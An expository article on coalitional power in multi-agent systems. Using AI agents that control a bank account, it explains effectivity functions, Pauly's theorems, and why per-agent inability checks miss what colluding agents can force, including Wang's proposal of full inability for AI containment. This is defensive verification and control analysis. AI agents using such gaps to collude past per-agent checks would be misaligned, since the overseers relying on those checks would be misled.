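# What groups of AI agents can do together, and whether checking each agent separately is enough

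## Agents, groups, moves and what it means to check an agent

In a multi-agent system, several agents act in the same environment. The agents can be people, robots or computer programs. Increasingly they are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email, a code repository or a bank account. Jamroga (2015), in *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, reviews the features that people usually ascribe to agents, such as autonomy, goals and intelligence, and treats only the ability to act as essential. Most of the theory needs only an agent that has a set of available actions and picks one. This definition leaves open whether the agent has a mind.

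People who build such systems tend to check them agent by agent, because the number of combinations of moves grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with two options each have 1,024 combinations in a single step. Checking agents separately saves a lot of work, provided that facts about the individual agents imply a fact about the group. Since about 1960, game theorists, logicians and computer scientists have studied when this holds.

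### The transfer example

Suppose two AI agents control a company account. One, the requester, can ask for a transfer, and the other, the approver, can sign it off. Each chooses "go" or "decline", and the money leaves the account only if both choose "go".

| | Approver: go | Approver: decline |
|---|---|---|
| **Requester: go** | transfer | no transfer |
| **Requester: decline** | no transfer | no transfer |

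Game theorists call a table like this a strategic game form. It has a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that gives one outcome for every combination of actions. Adding each player's preferences makes it a game. The rule has to take the whole combination as its input because, as *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (Pauly 2002) explains, a model that only lists the states each agent can bring about in isolation does not determine what happens when two agents act at once.

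A *coalition* is any set of agents considered as acting on a joint plan, whether or not they have agreed to one. The requester and the approver are each a coalition on their own. The pair is also a coalition, even if the two agents have never exchanged a message.

### Forcing and answering

A coalition *can force* a set of outcomes if it has a joint choice that guarantees an outcome in the set, whatever the others do. The definition uses sets because an agent can often narrow down the possible outcomes without determining which one occurs. *Logic for Social Software* (Pauly, 2001) uses an example from the literature in which Angelina may marry Edwin, marry a judge or stay single, and nobody marries against their will. By refusing, Edwin can force the set of two outcomes in which he is not the husband, but he cannot choose between them.

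In the transfer example, either agent can force "no transfer" by declining, but neither can force "transfer" alone, because the other might decline. Together they can force either outcome.

| Coalition | Sets of outcomes it can force |
|---|---|
| Requester alone | {no transfer}, {transfer, no transfer} |
| Approver alone | {no transfer}, {transfer, no transfer} |
| Both | {transfer}, {no transfer}, {transfer, no transfer} |

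The set containing both outcomes appears in every row because one of the two has to happen. A table that lists, for each coalition, every set of outcomes it can force is an *effectivity function*. The bottom row includes {transfer}, which neither agent can force alone. Pauly's 2001 thesis uses a game with this same layout to prove that individual powers do not always determine group powers.

There is a weaker kind of power. A coalition *can answer* into a set of outcomes if, for every choice by the others, it has some choice that leads into the set. The two definitions differ only in the order of "there is" and "for every". Write s for the coalition's choice, t for the choice of everyone else and X for the set of outcomes:

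- can force X: there is an s such that, for every t, the pair (s, t) leads into X
- can answer into X: for every t, there is an s such that the pair (s, t) leads into X

A coalition that can force a set can also answer into it, by making the same choice whatever the others do. In the transfer example, the converse also holds. The approver can answer into "no transfer", which it can also force. It cannot answer into "transfer", because no reply produces a transfer once the requester has declined.

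Showing how the two powers differ requires a different game, and the standard one is matching pennies. Two players each show a coin, heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins show the same face, and the mismatcher wins if they differ.

| | Mismatcher: heads | Mismatcher: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Matcher: heads** | matcher wins | mismatcher wins |
| **Matcher: tails** | mismatcher wins | matcher wins |

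Neither player can force a win, because each choice loses to one of the opponent's choices. If the matcher chooses heads, the mismatcher wins with tails, and if the matcher chooses tails, the mismatcher wins with heads. Likewise, the mismatcher loses whenever the matcher makes the same choice.

However, a player who sees the other's coin before choosing can always win. A matcher copies it, and a mismatcher shows the opposite face.

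In matching pennies, a player who tosses the coin wins half the time on average against any opponent who cannot predict the toss. *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (Aumann, 1961) defines forcing and answering, which it calls alpha-effectiveness and beta-effectiveness, in terms of such averages and lets players randomise. Under these definitions the two are equivalent in every two-player game, and the paper's example of a gap between them has three players. Matching pennies separates them only when "force" means "force for certain", which is the meaning used here unless chance is mentioned explicitly. That meaning is reasonable for a bank account, where an even chance of blocking a theft is a weak control.

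Matching pennies also shows that an agent can lack power in more than one way. Neither player alone can force a match or a mismatch, though the two together can force either. Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, calls the single player's position "full inability". The approver in the transfer example, by contrast, cannot force the transfer but can always block it. Wang proposes full inability as a design goal for AI containment, because a system that can guarantee that no breach occurs could use that power as leverage. This would be the wrong goal for the bank account, because the reason for having an approver is that it can block transfers. Wang adds that full inability secures no good outcome by itself and needs trusted supervisors with real powers alongside it.

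### Moving at once and moving in turn

A *simultaneous move* is a step in which every agent chooses without seeing the others' choices in that step. For example, two firms' AI agents might submit sealed bids in an auction for advertising space. The move is simultaneous even if one agent bids an hour before the other, as long as neither sees the other's bid.

In a *turn-based system*, exactly one agent chooses at each state, and later agents see what earlier ones chose. For example, a writing agent drafts an email, and a reviewing agent reads the draft before sending it.

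The transfer is simultaneous if the two agents submit their decisions separately and the bank's software compares them, and turn-based if the approver reads the request before deciding. The difference can matter a great deal. In matching pennies, neither player can guarantee a win when both move simultaneously, but the second player can when they take turns.

Both kinds of move fit into one mathematical model. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) describes systems that run through a series of states. At each state, every player picks a move, and the moves together determine the next state. A turn-based system is a special case where only one player has a real choice at each state. Jamroga does the same by giving every waiting player only one action, "pass".

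An agent's power over many steps can differ from what a single step suggests, and may consist entirely of preventing outcomes. In one of Jamroga's examples, two robots push a carriage round a loop with three positions. At each step, each robot either pushes or waits. The carriage stays where it is if both push or both wait. If only one pushes, it moves one position, clockwise or anticlockwise depending on which robot pushed. Together the robots can take the carriage to any position. Neither robot alone can hold it still or ensure that it ever reaches a given position, but either can keep it out of a chosen position for ever, by waiting when the carriage is at one of the other two positions and pushing when it is at the other.

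### What an agent could do and what it will do

All of this concerns only what agents could do. Pauly's thesis deals with "what players can do, not with what they should or will do". An effectivity function contains no information about anyone's preferences.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how much that leaves out. Two players each cooperate or defect. In Jamroga's version, both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. As a coalition, the two can force any outcome, including 3 each. But each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so self-interested players who cannot make binding agreements will probably end up with 1 each.

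An AI agent's power, or what it could do, depends on its permissions and tools, and on what the other agents' permissions allow them to block. Taking away the approver's access to the account, for example, changes its power. An agent's behaviour, or what it will do, depends on the rule it uses to pick among its options. Retraining the approver or rewriting its instructions changes that rule. Game theorists call such a rule a strategy, and Jamroga describes it as a function from everything the agent has perceived so far to an action.

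Evidence about how an agent behaves is weak evidence about what it has the power to do, and vice versa. An approver that has declined ten thousand requests in a row still has the power to approve the next one. A limit on an agent's power holds even if nobody understands the agent's behaviour, or if an attacker has taken the agent over, as long as the attacker gains no new permissions. Such limits are therefore attractive for systems whose behaviour nobody can fully predict.

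### Three ways to check an agent

Suppose the company wants to ensure that no money leaves the account without a genuine invoice. It could try to establish at least three things about each agent.

An *inability check* shows that the agent alone cannot force the bad outcome. In the transfer example, both agents pass because a payment on a fake invoice needs "go" from each of them. The check concerns only what the agent can do, so the company can often do it by looking at permissions, without studying the agent's behaviour.

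If an agent passes the inability check, this shows only that the others can answer into safety, meaning that for each of the agent's choices they have some reply that avoids the harm. They may still be unable to force safety if they have to choose without seeing what the agent did. If a match in matching pennies were harmful, each player would pass the check because neither can force a match, but neither could force a mismatch either. In the transfer example, each agent can force safety because it can block the payment without knowing what the other has chosen.

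An *unconditional guarantee* shows that the agent's actual behaviour meets a requirement whatever the other agents do. An approver that looks up every invoice in a reliable register, and declines whenever it finds no match, keeps the company's rule even if the requester is dishonest. This requires much more than an inability check, because somebody has to know how the agent behaves on every input the others could send, including inputs designed to fool it.

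A *conditional guarantee* establishes that an agent keeps a requirement as long as the other agents keep theirs. For example, an approver that checks only the amount and the payee keeps the rule as long as the requester attaches genuine invoices. Computer scientists call this an assume-guarantee contract and have built methods for using such contracts between components to prove whole systems correct.

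Alur and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between the inability check and the unconditional guarantee, but for hardware and software components. Their "adversarial invariance" means that a condition stays true of a component however the other components behave. Their "collaborative invariance" requires only that the component cannot break the condition on its own, so the others may cooperate to keep it true.

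The type of requirement matters as well as the type of check. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, so any violation shows up after finitely many steps. The company's rule is a safety property because any payment on a fake invoice happens at a particular moment, and a complete record up to that moment proves the violation.

By contrast, no finite record can show that the company has broken a requirement to eventually pay every genuine invoice, because it might still pay an outstanding bill tomorrow. Computer scientists call a requirement that something good eventually happens a liveness property. Adding a deadline turns this one into a safety property. If the company must pay within 30 days, the record on day 31 shows whether it did.

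"Safety" in this sense is narrower than in ordinary talk about AI. An approver that declines every request satisfies every safety property about wrongful payments, even though it also stops the company from paying its bills.

### Where the ideas come from

The study of what groups can force began in game theory. Aumann's *Acceptable points in general cooperative n-person games*, a chapter from 1959, asked which results of a game would last if the same players played it repeatedly. The 1961 paper, whose basic ideas Aumann credits jointly to himself and Bezalel Peleg, then compared forcing with answering. Answering turned out to be the notion that fitted repeated play, because a group that breaks an arrangement for a quick gain has to reckon with the others' replies in later rounds.

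In 1982 Hervé Moulin and Peleg studied the effectivity function itself in *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory*. They considered a committee whose members can vote in blocs. For each bloc and each set of outcomes, the function records whether the bloc can force the final decision into that set. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) traces the approach to work by Rosenthal in 1972.

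Researchers in artificial intelligence came to the subject separately, by trying to express ability in formal logic. Jamroga dates these attempts back to at least 1969, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wrote that they wanted a program to decide what to do by inferring that a certain strategy would achieve a certain goal. The two lines of research converged around 2000. Pauly's *Coalition Logic* is a formal language for stating what each coalition can force in one step, with its meaning defined directly in terms of effectivity functions. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman independently developed alternating-time temporal logic, which covers many steps and can express that a coalition can keep a condition true forever or eventually bring it about.

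Alur and colleagues were motivated by a problem in verifying the memory system of Gigamax, a multiprocessor computer. Engineers had wanted to show that no processor could be permanently locked out of memory, but the logic they used could express only that a processor would get access if all the processors cooperated. Alur and colleagues wanted to express that it could get access no matter what the others did.

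The work that followed addresses two questions. The first is when the powers of single agents determine the powers of every coalition, and whether the answer changes if agents move in turn rather than at the same time. The second is what follows for the whole system if every agent passes an inability check, or gives an unconditional or a conditional guarantee.

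## Proofs about one simultaneous move

Pauly proved in a 2001 thesis that when all agents move at once, the powers of individual agents do not determine the powers of groups. Still, what each member can force sets a minimum for the group's power, and what each outsider can force sets a maximum. Recording the outcomes in more detail can make the minimum equal to the group's actual power.

### Which tables of powers are possible

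Some tables of powers cannot come from any game. Suppose a table lists the requester as able to force {transfer} and the approver as able to force {no transfer}. If both used their powers in the same step, the money would have to both leave the account and stay in it.

Pauly looks for conditions that exclude all the impossible tables and no others. One condition is part of the definition of an effectivity function: a coalition that can force a set can also force any larger set, by making the same choice. There are four more:

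- No coalition can force the empty set, because some outcome always occurs.
- Every coalition can force the set of all outcomes, because nothing else can occur.
- *Superadditivity*: if two coalitions with no common member can force X and Y, then together they can force X and Y at once, meaning an outcome that lies in both sets.
- *Maximality for the group of all agents*: unless the outcome is bound to fall outside X, all the agents together can force X.

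Pauly states the maximality condition using the empty coalition, which has no members. It makes no choices, so it can force only what happens whatever everybody does. Write N for the group of all agents, E(C) for the collection of sets that coalition C can force, and not-X for the outcomes outside X. The condition is then:

- if not-X is not in E(∅), then X is in E(N)

In the transfer example, nothing guarantees that the money stays in the account, so the requester and the approver together must be able to force {transfer}, which they do by both choosing "go".

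Every game meets these conditions. For superadditivity, suppose one coalition has a joint choice that guarantees an outcome in X whatever the other agents do, and a separate coalition has one that guarantees an outcome in Y. The two coalitions can make these choices in the same step, so the outcome lies in both X and Y. This argument assumes that agents are independent, meaning that what one agent can do never depends on what another does in the same step.

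### Building a game from a table

The harder half of Pauly's theorem is that every table meeting the conditions comes from some game. The proof constructs one. In the constructed game, an agent's move has three parts:

1. For every coalition it belongs to, the agent names a set which that coalition can force according to the table.
2. The agent picks a whole number.
3. The agent picks a rule that selects one outcome from any nonempty set.

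A sorting procedure then determines the outcome. All agents start in a single group. The procedure splits the group so that two agents stay together only if they named the same set for that group, and repeats this for each new group until nothing changes. Each final group forces the set its members agreed on. By superadditivity, all the agents together can force the overlap of these sets, so the overlap cannot be empty. If it contains several outcomes, the procedure adds up the agents' numbers, divides the total by the number of agents and uses the remainder to pick an agent, whose rule selects the outcome.

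This game gives each coalition exactly the powers in its row of the table. Suppose first that the table lets coalition C force X. The members of C can all name X for every coalition that includes C, because a coalition has all the powers of the smaller coalitions within it. They then stay together whatever the other agents do, so the outcome lies in X.

Suppose that the table does not let C force X. The agents outside C can stay together by all naming the set of all outcomes, which restricts nothing. The remaining overlap is a set that C could force without them, so it must contain at least one outcome outside X. One of the agents outside C can pick its number so that it gets to choose, and then select that outcome.

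In the game constructed from the transfer table, if both agents name {transfer} for the pair, they stay together and the money leaves. If the approver names {no transfer} both for the pair and for itself, the money stays, because either the requester agrees or the two separate and the approver forces {no transfer} alone. This game has far more moves than "go" and "decline", but the same table of powers.

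### A correction for infinitely many outcomes

The theorem holds if the number of outcomes is finite. *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions* (Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini, 2013) showed that it can fail if the number is infinite. The paper's counterexample has a single agent, and the outcomes are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. According to the table, the agent can force every infinite set of numbers and no finite one, while the empty coalition can force every set that leaves out only finitely many numbers. The table meets all of Pauly's conditions, but no game has this table. In a game with one agent, each action leads to one particular number, so the agent can force the set containing just that number.

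Goranko and colleagues also found the faulty step, in which the members of a coalition name the set they want to force. The empty coalition has no members to do so. As a result, the constructed game can give the wrong powers to the empty coalition and to the group of all agents, though it gives every other coalition the right ones.

The theorem holds if we add one condition: whenever all the agents together can force a set of outcomes, they can also force some single outcome in it. If there are finitely many outcomes, this condition follows from Pauly's, so nothing changes for the bank account. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) derives the corrected theorem differently, from an older theorem of Peleg's.

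Goranko and colleagues show that adding one more player, a "decider" who settles whatever the others leave open, turns any table that fails the extra condition into a real game. Each coalition of the original agents, except the empty one, keeps the powers it had. The table can therefore be read as describing agents whose choices leave part of the outcome to something else, such as chance.

### Why single agents' powers are not enough

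Pauly calls a class of effectivity functions *individually determined* if any two of them that agree about every single agent also agree about every coalition. He proves in Theorem 2.35 of the thesis that the class of effectivity functions that come from games is not individually determined, so a complete list of what each agent can do alone does not always determine what every group can do.

The proof needs two games in which each agent alone has the same powers but the pair has different powers. The first is the transfer example. In the second, the bank has frozen the account, so the agents have the same two options but the money stays in the account whatever they choose.

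| Choices | Live account | Frozen account |
|---|---|---|
| Both go | transfer | no transfer |
| Only the requester goes | no transfer | no transfer |
| Only the approver goes | no transfer | no transfer |
| Both decline | no transfer | no transfer |

In the live account, each agent can force {no transfer} but not {transfer}. In the frozen account, no transfer ever happens, so each agent can force {no transfer} with either choice and cannot force {transfer}. In both accounts, each agent can also force the set of both outcomes. Each agent therefore has the same powers in both accounts.

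The two agents can force {transfer} in the live account by both choosing "go", but they cannot force it in the frozen account. The pair's powers therefore differ between the accounts, which completes the proof.

Pauly points out that both games are determined, meaning that a coalition can force the outcome into a set whenever the others cannot force it outside that set. In such games, a coalition gains no power by seeing the others' moves before choosing its own. The failure is therefore not caused by the kind of guesswork found in matching pennies.

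The same comparison works for larger groups. Suppose money leaves only if ten agents all choose "go". Any coalition of one to nine agents can force {no transfer} but not {transfer}, and this stays true if the bank freezes the account. Knowing the powers of all 1,022 of these coalitions is therefore not enough to tell whether the ten agents together can move the money.

There is an exception for games in which one agent alone decides the outcome. Pauly's theorem says that these are individually determined.

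### What single agents' powers do show

Superadditivity gives a lower bound on what a group can force. If one member can force the outcome into one set and another member can force it into a second set, together they can force it into the overlap. In the transfer example, each agent can force {no transfer} and {transfer, no transfer}. The overlaps of these sets are the same two sets, so the bound implies that the pair can block the transfer. The pair can also make the transfer, but that does not follow from the bound.

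The bound is more informative for the two robots that push a carriage round a loop. *State and Path Coalition Effectivity Models for Logics of Multi-Player Games* (Goranko and Jamroga, 2012) lists every coalition's powers in a version of this game with a token on a triangular board. If the current position is 0 and the other two are 1 and 2, each robot can force the next position to be in {0, 1} or in {0, 2} by choosing whether to push or wait. Neither robot alone can force {0}, which means keeping the carriage still, but together they can, because {0} is the overlap of {0, 1} and {0, 2}. The pair can also force {1} or {2} by having one robot push while the other waits, although no overlap of their separate powers gives either set.

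The upper bound comes from the agents outside the group. If the outsiders can force X, the group cannot force not-X, since otherwise both sides could use their powers at once and no outcome would be possible. Pauly and Wang both derive this rule, which they call regularity, from superadditivity. The bound gives the right answer for the approver alone. The requester can force {no transfer}, so the approver cannot force {transfer}.

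The upper bound can guarantee that a group cannot force an outcome. Suppose the company adds a treasurer who can block any payment. The treasurer can force {no transfer}, so the requester and the approver cannot force {transfer}, even if they coordinate perfectly. An agent who can block an outcome prevents every coalition without that agent from forcing it. Proving that the requester cannot make a transfer alone limits only what the requester can do without help.

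The upper bound is not always exact, because it includes every set of outcomes that a group could guarantee if it saw the others' moves first, and the group cannot always force these sets when everyone moves at once. For example, a robot that saw the other's move could always keep the carriage still by copying it. The bound therefore does not rule out {0} for a single robot, although neither robot can force it.

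The group of all agents has no outsiders, so only the empty coalition can limit its power. The maximality condition makes this bound exact, so the whole group can force a transfer unless the money is certain to stay. The money is certain to stay in the frozen account but not in the live one. Neither agent's list of powers includes this fact, so the company has to check separately whether any combination of moves leads to a transfer.

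### Inabilities do not add up

An inability check looks for the absence of a power, and absences combine differently from powers. Superadditivity lets two coalitions combine what they can do. Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Inability*, asks whether a similar rule holds for what they cannot do:

- if C cannot force X, and D cannot force Y, then C and D together cannot force X and Y at once

Wang proves that this rule is false, even if C and D share no members. The counterexample has the same layout as the transfer, with the requester as C, the approver as D, and {transfer} as both X and Y.

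If a group of agents cannot force an outcome, no smaller group within it can either, because the larger group can force any outcome that the smaller one can. A company worried about collusion among up to three agents therefore needs to check only the groups of three.

Checking the group of all agents would cover every possible coalition at once, but Wang shows that this group is unable to force an outcome only if no combination of moves leads to it. The company can't rule out all transfers in this way, because it needs to pay its bills. It could rule out payments on fake invoices, but then something other than the agents' choices, such as the bank's software, has to stop those payments.

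Checking related harms separately can miss what even a single agent can do, because an agent may be able to force one of two harms to occur without being able to force either one in particular. Suppose the requester can send a payment to a fraudster who has two bank accounts, and the approver can choose only which account receives it. The requester cannot force the money into a particular account, but it can force the money into one of the two. Wang proves the general point with a similar example. An agent that cannot force any payment to the fraudster also cannot force a payment to a particular account, so an inability check should use the broadest description of the harm.

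### How finely the outcomes are recorded

The gap between the members' powers and the group's power depends partly on which outcomes count as the same. In a simple version of the coordinated attack problem, a standard example, two generals facing an enemy fortress win if both attack and lose otherwise. *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* uses variations on this problem to examine whether joint ability also depends on what the generals know. Under the interpretation of joint ability used in Pauly's theorem, only the available actions matter, so the pair can force a win.

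If the only outcomes are "win" and "loss", this is the transfer example again, and no overlap of the generals' sets gives {win}. Now record four outcomes instead of two:

| | General B attacks | General B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **General A attacks** | victory | A's army beaten |
| **General A waits** | B's army beaten | no battle |

A forces {victory, A's army beaten} by attacking, and B forces {victory, B's army beaten} by attacking, so if both attack, the outcome is victory, the only one in both sets. Each of the other three outcomes is also the overlap of one row and one column, so the members' sets now determine everything the pair can do. The armies have the same options as before, and only the record has changed.

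Game theorists call a game form *rectangular* if, whenever several combinations of choices lead to the same outcome, every mixture of those combinations leads to it too. The four-outcome table is rectangular because each outcome occupies a single cell. The version with "win" and "loss" is not rectangular, because A attacking alone and B attacking alone both lead to a loss, but combining A's choice in the first case with B's choice in the second leads to a win. *Rectangularity and Tightness* uses the property to characterise games of perfect information, in which players move in turn.

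In a rectangular game, the powers of single agents determine the powers of every coalition that has members. Suppose each member of a coalition makes a choice that, taken separately, leaves some outcome x possible. Then for each member, there is a combination of all agents' moves that includes its choice and leads to x. We can form a new combination by taking each member's choice from its own combination and the outsiders' choices from any one of them. Because the game is rectangular, the new combination also leads to x, so the members' joint choice leaves x possible. Each member's choice leaves a set of outcomes possible, and the overlap of these sets is therefore exactly what the coalition can force with its joint choice.

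Some formal models of multi-agent systems have this property built in. *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* describes two kinds of model for alternating-time temporal logic. In the earlier kind, the alternating transition system, an agent's move is a set of possible next states. The sets that the agents choose must have exactly one state in common, which becomes the next state. A designer who starts with the states "win" and "loss" therefore has to split "loss" into several states before the model can represent the coordinated attack.

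A test log that records only "pass" or "fail" therefore omits information about what groups can do. Suppose the company logs a pass whenever the money stays in the account. A test in which the requester asked for a fraudulent payment and the approver declined gets the same entry as one in which neither agent did anything, even though half of the harmful combination was already in place in the first test. If the company also logs what each agent chose, it can tell these tests apart. It can also tell the live account from the frozen one, because "both go, money left the account" is a possible entry only for the live account.

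The detailed log does not reduce the amount of testing. To list every outcome that the requester's "go" leaves possible, the company has to know what happens for each combination of choices by the other agents. With ten agents and two options each, there are 512 combinations for one choice by one agent.

### What a complete table still leaves out

A table that covers every coalition can still omit something important. *Representation Theorems for Actual Powers over Two-Agent General Concurrent Game Frames* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026) gives an example in which two robots control a warehouse gate. The senior robot can open the gate, close it or delegate the decision. The junior robot chooses "open" or "close", but its choice matters only if the senior robot delegates. Delegation works in one version of the system and is broken in the other, where the gate closes whenever the senior robot delegates.

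Both versions have the same table of powers for every coalition. The senior robot can force the gate open or closed, and the junior robot can force neither. Every row includes the set {open, closed} regardless, so the table does not show whether the senior robot can leave the outcome undecided.

Chen and colleagues therefore record the exact set of outcomes that each joint choice leaves possible, which they call an actual power. The senior robot has {open, closed} as an actual power only if delegation works. They prove which tables of actual powers can come from a game with two agents, but their method does not extend directly to three or more. *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames* (2026) covers games without independence of agents.

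Actual powers also distinguish the two games in Pauly's proof. The requester's "go" leaves both outcomes possible in the live account, but only "no transfer" in the frozen account. In general, if one agent's choice leaves an outcome possible, some combination of all the agents' moves produces it. The exact sets of outcomes that any one agent's choices leave possible therefore show every outcome that all the agents can bring about together.

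Knowing what each agent can do alone is not enough to work out what a group of some of the agents can do together. Suppose three agents each set a switch to on or off. In one system, a door unlocks if the first and second switches match. In another, it unlocks if the second and third match. No single agent can guarantee that the door will be locked or unlocked in either system, so the agents' individual powers are the same in both. But the first two agents can guarantee that the door unlocks only in the first system. In the second, whatever they choose, the door stays locked if the third agent's switch differs from the second's.

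## Proofs about moves made in turn

When agents take turns, only one agent decides each step, so for that step, what each agent can do alone determines what every group can do. Over two or more steps, knowing only what each agent can achieve alone from start to finish doesn't always determine what groups can achieve. A full description of who decides what at each state is still enough to work out what any group can do.

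### One agent decides the step

Suppose the requester has asked for a transfer and only the approver can move next. The approver can force {transfer} by approving and {no transfer} by declining. The requester can force only {transfer, no transfer}, meaning that one of the two will happen, which is certain anyway. Any coalition that includes the approver has the approver's powers, and any other coalition has only the requester's. Pauly calls the agent in the approver's position a local dictator.

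Theorem 2.32 of Pauly's thesis makes it possible to recognise such a step from its table of powers alone. As before, N is the group of all agents and E(C) is the collection of sets that coalition C can force. The condition is:

- if X is in E(N), then X is in E({i}) for some agent i

The condition is that whatever all the agents can force together, some agent can force alone. A step with a dictator meets this condition. The theorem also includes the converse, that every step meeting the condition has a dictator. This half is surprising because the condition seems to allow one agent to control some outcomes and another agent to control the rest.

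To prove the converse, take any game that meets the condition. If only one outcome is possible, every agent is trivially a dictator. Otherwise, pick two possible outcomes, x and y. Some combination of moves leads to x, so all the agents together can force {x}, and by the condition some agent i can force {x} alone. Likewise, some agent j can force {y} alone. If i and j were different agents, they could force x and y in the same step, which is impossible, so they are the same agent. Repeating the argument with x and each other possible outcome shows that this agent can force every outcome.

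So if no single agent decides a step, the agents can together force something that none of them can force alone. In the simultaneous transfer, they can together force {transfer}. The proof starts from an actual game, so if there are infinitely many outcomes, the table must also meet the extra condition that Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini added to Pauly's list.

### Replacing groups with their members

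In Coalition Logic, [C]p means that coalition C can force p to be true at the next state. Here p can be any statement about a state, including another statement about what some coalition can force. Pauly's Theorem 3.35 covers systems in which agents move in turn. For these systems, every statement about groups has an equivalent that mentions only single agents:

- "C can force p next" becomes "some member of C can force p next"

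If the agent who decides the step belongs to coalition C, then C has exactly that agent's powers. If not, C can force p only if p will hold whatever happens, and then every member can force p too. The empty coalition has no members, so it needs its own rule, which replaces "p is certain to hold next" with "no agent can force p to be false next". The full translation also has a separate clause for states where the game has ended.

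The translation also works on statements inside other statements. Take the claim that the requester (agent 1) and the approver (agent 2) can together force a state from which they can together force a transfer. With p for "the money has left", it translates as follows:

- [{1, 2}][{1, 2}]p becomes [1]([1]p or [2]p) or [2]([1]p or [2]p)

No such translation exists when agents move simultaneously. The same statements about single agents are true of the live and frozen accounts from the previous section, but "the pair can force a transfer next" is true only of the live account. Pauly uses two games of this kind to prove that, when moves are simultaneous, the language of groups can express more than the language of single agents.

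### The transfer in two steps

Now suppose every step of the transfer happens in turn. The requester first either sends a request or does nothing. If it does nothing, the money stays where it is and the game ends. If it sends a request, the approver reads it and then approves or declines.

To see what each agent can achieve from start to finish, list each agent's strategies, or complete plans, for the whole process.

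| | Approver: approve if asked | Approver: decline if asked |
|---|---|---|
| **Requester: send request** | transfer | no transfer |
| **Requester: do nothing** | no transfer | no transfer |

This is the same table as for the simultaneous transfer, so every coalition has the same powers as before. If the bank freezes the account, "approve" has no effect. Each agent then keeps the same powers from start to finish, but the pair can no longer make a transfer. So the agents' individual powers again do not determine the pair's power.

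Theorem 3.35 still holds, because it concerns the next step from a given state. Once the request has arrived, the approver alone can force a transfer in the live account but not in the frozen one. Checking only what the approver can guarantee from the start misses this difference, because the requester might never ask.

The gap can be much wider. Pauly gives an example with three agents and three outcomes, a, b and c. Agent 1 chooses whether agent 2 or agent 3 will decide, and the chosen agent picks the outcome. No agent alone can force or rule out any outcome, because agent 1 doesn't make the pick and agents 2 and 3 can't ensure that they are chosen. But any two agents can force any outcome. Agents 1 and 2 can do it by giving the decision to agent 2, and agents 2 and 3 can do it by agreeing on a pick in advance.

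Pauly uses the example to show that a voting procedure can give every majority full control over the result even though a single agent decides each step. The example also shows that inability checks on each agent can miss what two agents can do together. If outcome a is a fraudulent payment, all three agents pass the check, but any two of them can make the payment.

### When the number of steps has no limit

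A statement about single agents can accurately describe the two-step transfer: the requester can force a state from which the approver can force a transfer. Procedures with more steps need longer statements. If the number of steps has no limit, it is not obvious that any finite statement can describe the procedure.

Pauly's Theorem 4.12 concerns a richer language, which can also express that an agent or a group can eventually bring something about or can keep something true for ever. The theorem shows that some statements about groups in this language have no equivalent about single agents, even if agents move in turn.

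The proof uses a game with two infinite rows of states. In terms of payments, the bottom row consists of files that still need signatures, five at state t₅, four at t₄, and so on down to t₀, where the money leaves. Agent 1 signs at odd-numbered states and agent 2 at even-numbered ones. Instead of signing, the agent whose turn it is can cancel, which moves the file to the top row. There, neither agent has a choice, and the file passes through s₅, s₄ and so on until it closes at s₀. Agent 1 wins if the file reaches t₀, and agent 2 wins if it reaches s₀.

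The statement "the two agents together can eventually bring about a win for agent 1" is true at every state in the bottom row, because both agents can keep signing, and false at every state in the top row. So it is true at infinitely many states and false at infinitely many others.

No statement about single agents has this pattern. Each one is either true at only finitely many states or false at only finitely many, so far enough along the rows it has the same truth value everywhere. The proof builds up statements from simple ones and checks that this property survives each step:

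1. "Agent 1 has won" is true only at t₀, and "agent 2 has won" only at s₀.
2. Joining statements with "or", or putting "not" in front of one, preserves the property.
3. "Agent 1 can force p next" depends only on whether p holds at the neighbouring states. Far along the rows p has the same truth value everywhere, so the new statement does too.
4. "Agent 1 can eventually bring about p" is true wherever p is already true, so it has the property if p is false at only finitely many states. If p is true at only finitely many states, there are two cases. If one of them is in the top row, agent 1 can reach it from anywhere far enough along by cancelling at the first chance. If they are all in the bottom row, agent 2 can cancel before the file gets there, so agent 1 cannot guarantee p from far away.

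Statements about what agent 1 can keep true forever follow from the last step, because in this game agent 1 can keep p true exactly when agent 2 cannot eventually make it false. Only the two agents together can keep a file in the bottom row for as long as necessary, and no finite list of facts about what each can do alone expresses that.

The proof depends on the game being infinite. In a game with n states, a group that can reach a goal at all can reach it within n steps. The claim that it can reach the goal is therefore equivalent to a chain of one-step statements, and Theorem 3.35 translates each of them. However, the resulting translation is different for each n. Pauly conjectures that no single translation works for all finite games either.

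### Working out a group's reach from a map

A company that runs a finite turn-based system needs to know what groups can do in that system, and doesn't need a formula that covers every possible system. It can work this out from what each agent can force in one step at each state. If a state has several possible next states, only the agent who decides there can force a single one of them, so the company can tell from these one-step powers who decides and what the options are.

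The calculation works backwards from the outcome of interest. Write X for the set of target states and C for the coalition. Start with the set W₀ = X, and in each round build a larger set:

- Wₖ₊₁ contains everything in Wₖ, plus every state at which C can force the next state to be in Wₖ

In a turn-based system, a state joins the set in either of two cases:

- a member of C decides there, and at least one option leads into the set
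- an outsider decides there, and every option leads into the set

The calculation stops when a round adds nothing, after at most as many rounds as there are states. Goranko and Jamroga define a coalition's long-run powers by repeating its one-step powers in this way.

This payment system has six states and three agents: the requester, the approver, and a new router. The router decides whether a request goes straight to the approver or gets a query first.

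| State | Who decides | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Start | requester | submit → Routing; stop → Closed |
| Routing | router | fast track → Approval; check → Query |
| Query | requester | answer → Approval; withdraw → Closed |
| Approval | approver | approve → Paid; decline → Closed |
| Paid | nobody | the money has left |
| Closed | nobody | the money stays |

Suppose the company wants to know from which states the requester and the approver can together force a payment, whatever the router does. The set starts with Paid and grows as follows:

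1. Approval joins, because the approver can approve.
2. Query joins, because the requester can answer and so move to Approval. Routing has to wait, because one of the router's options leads to Query, which was not in the set after round 1.
3. Routing joins, because both of the router's options now lead into the set.
4. Start joins, because the requester can submit.

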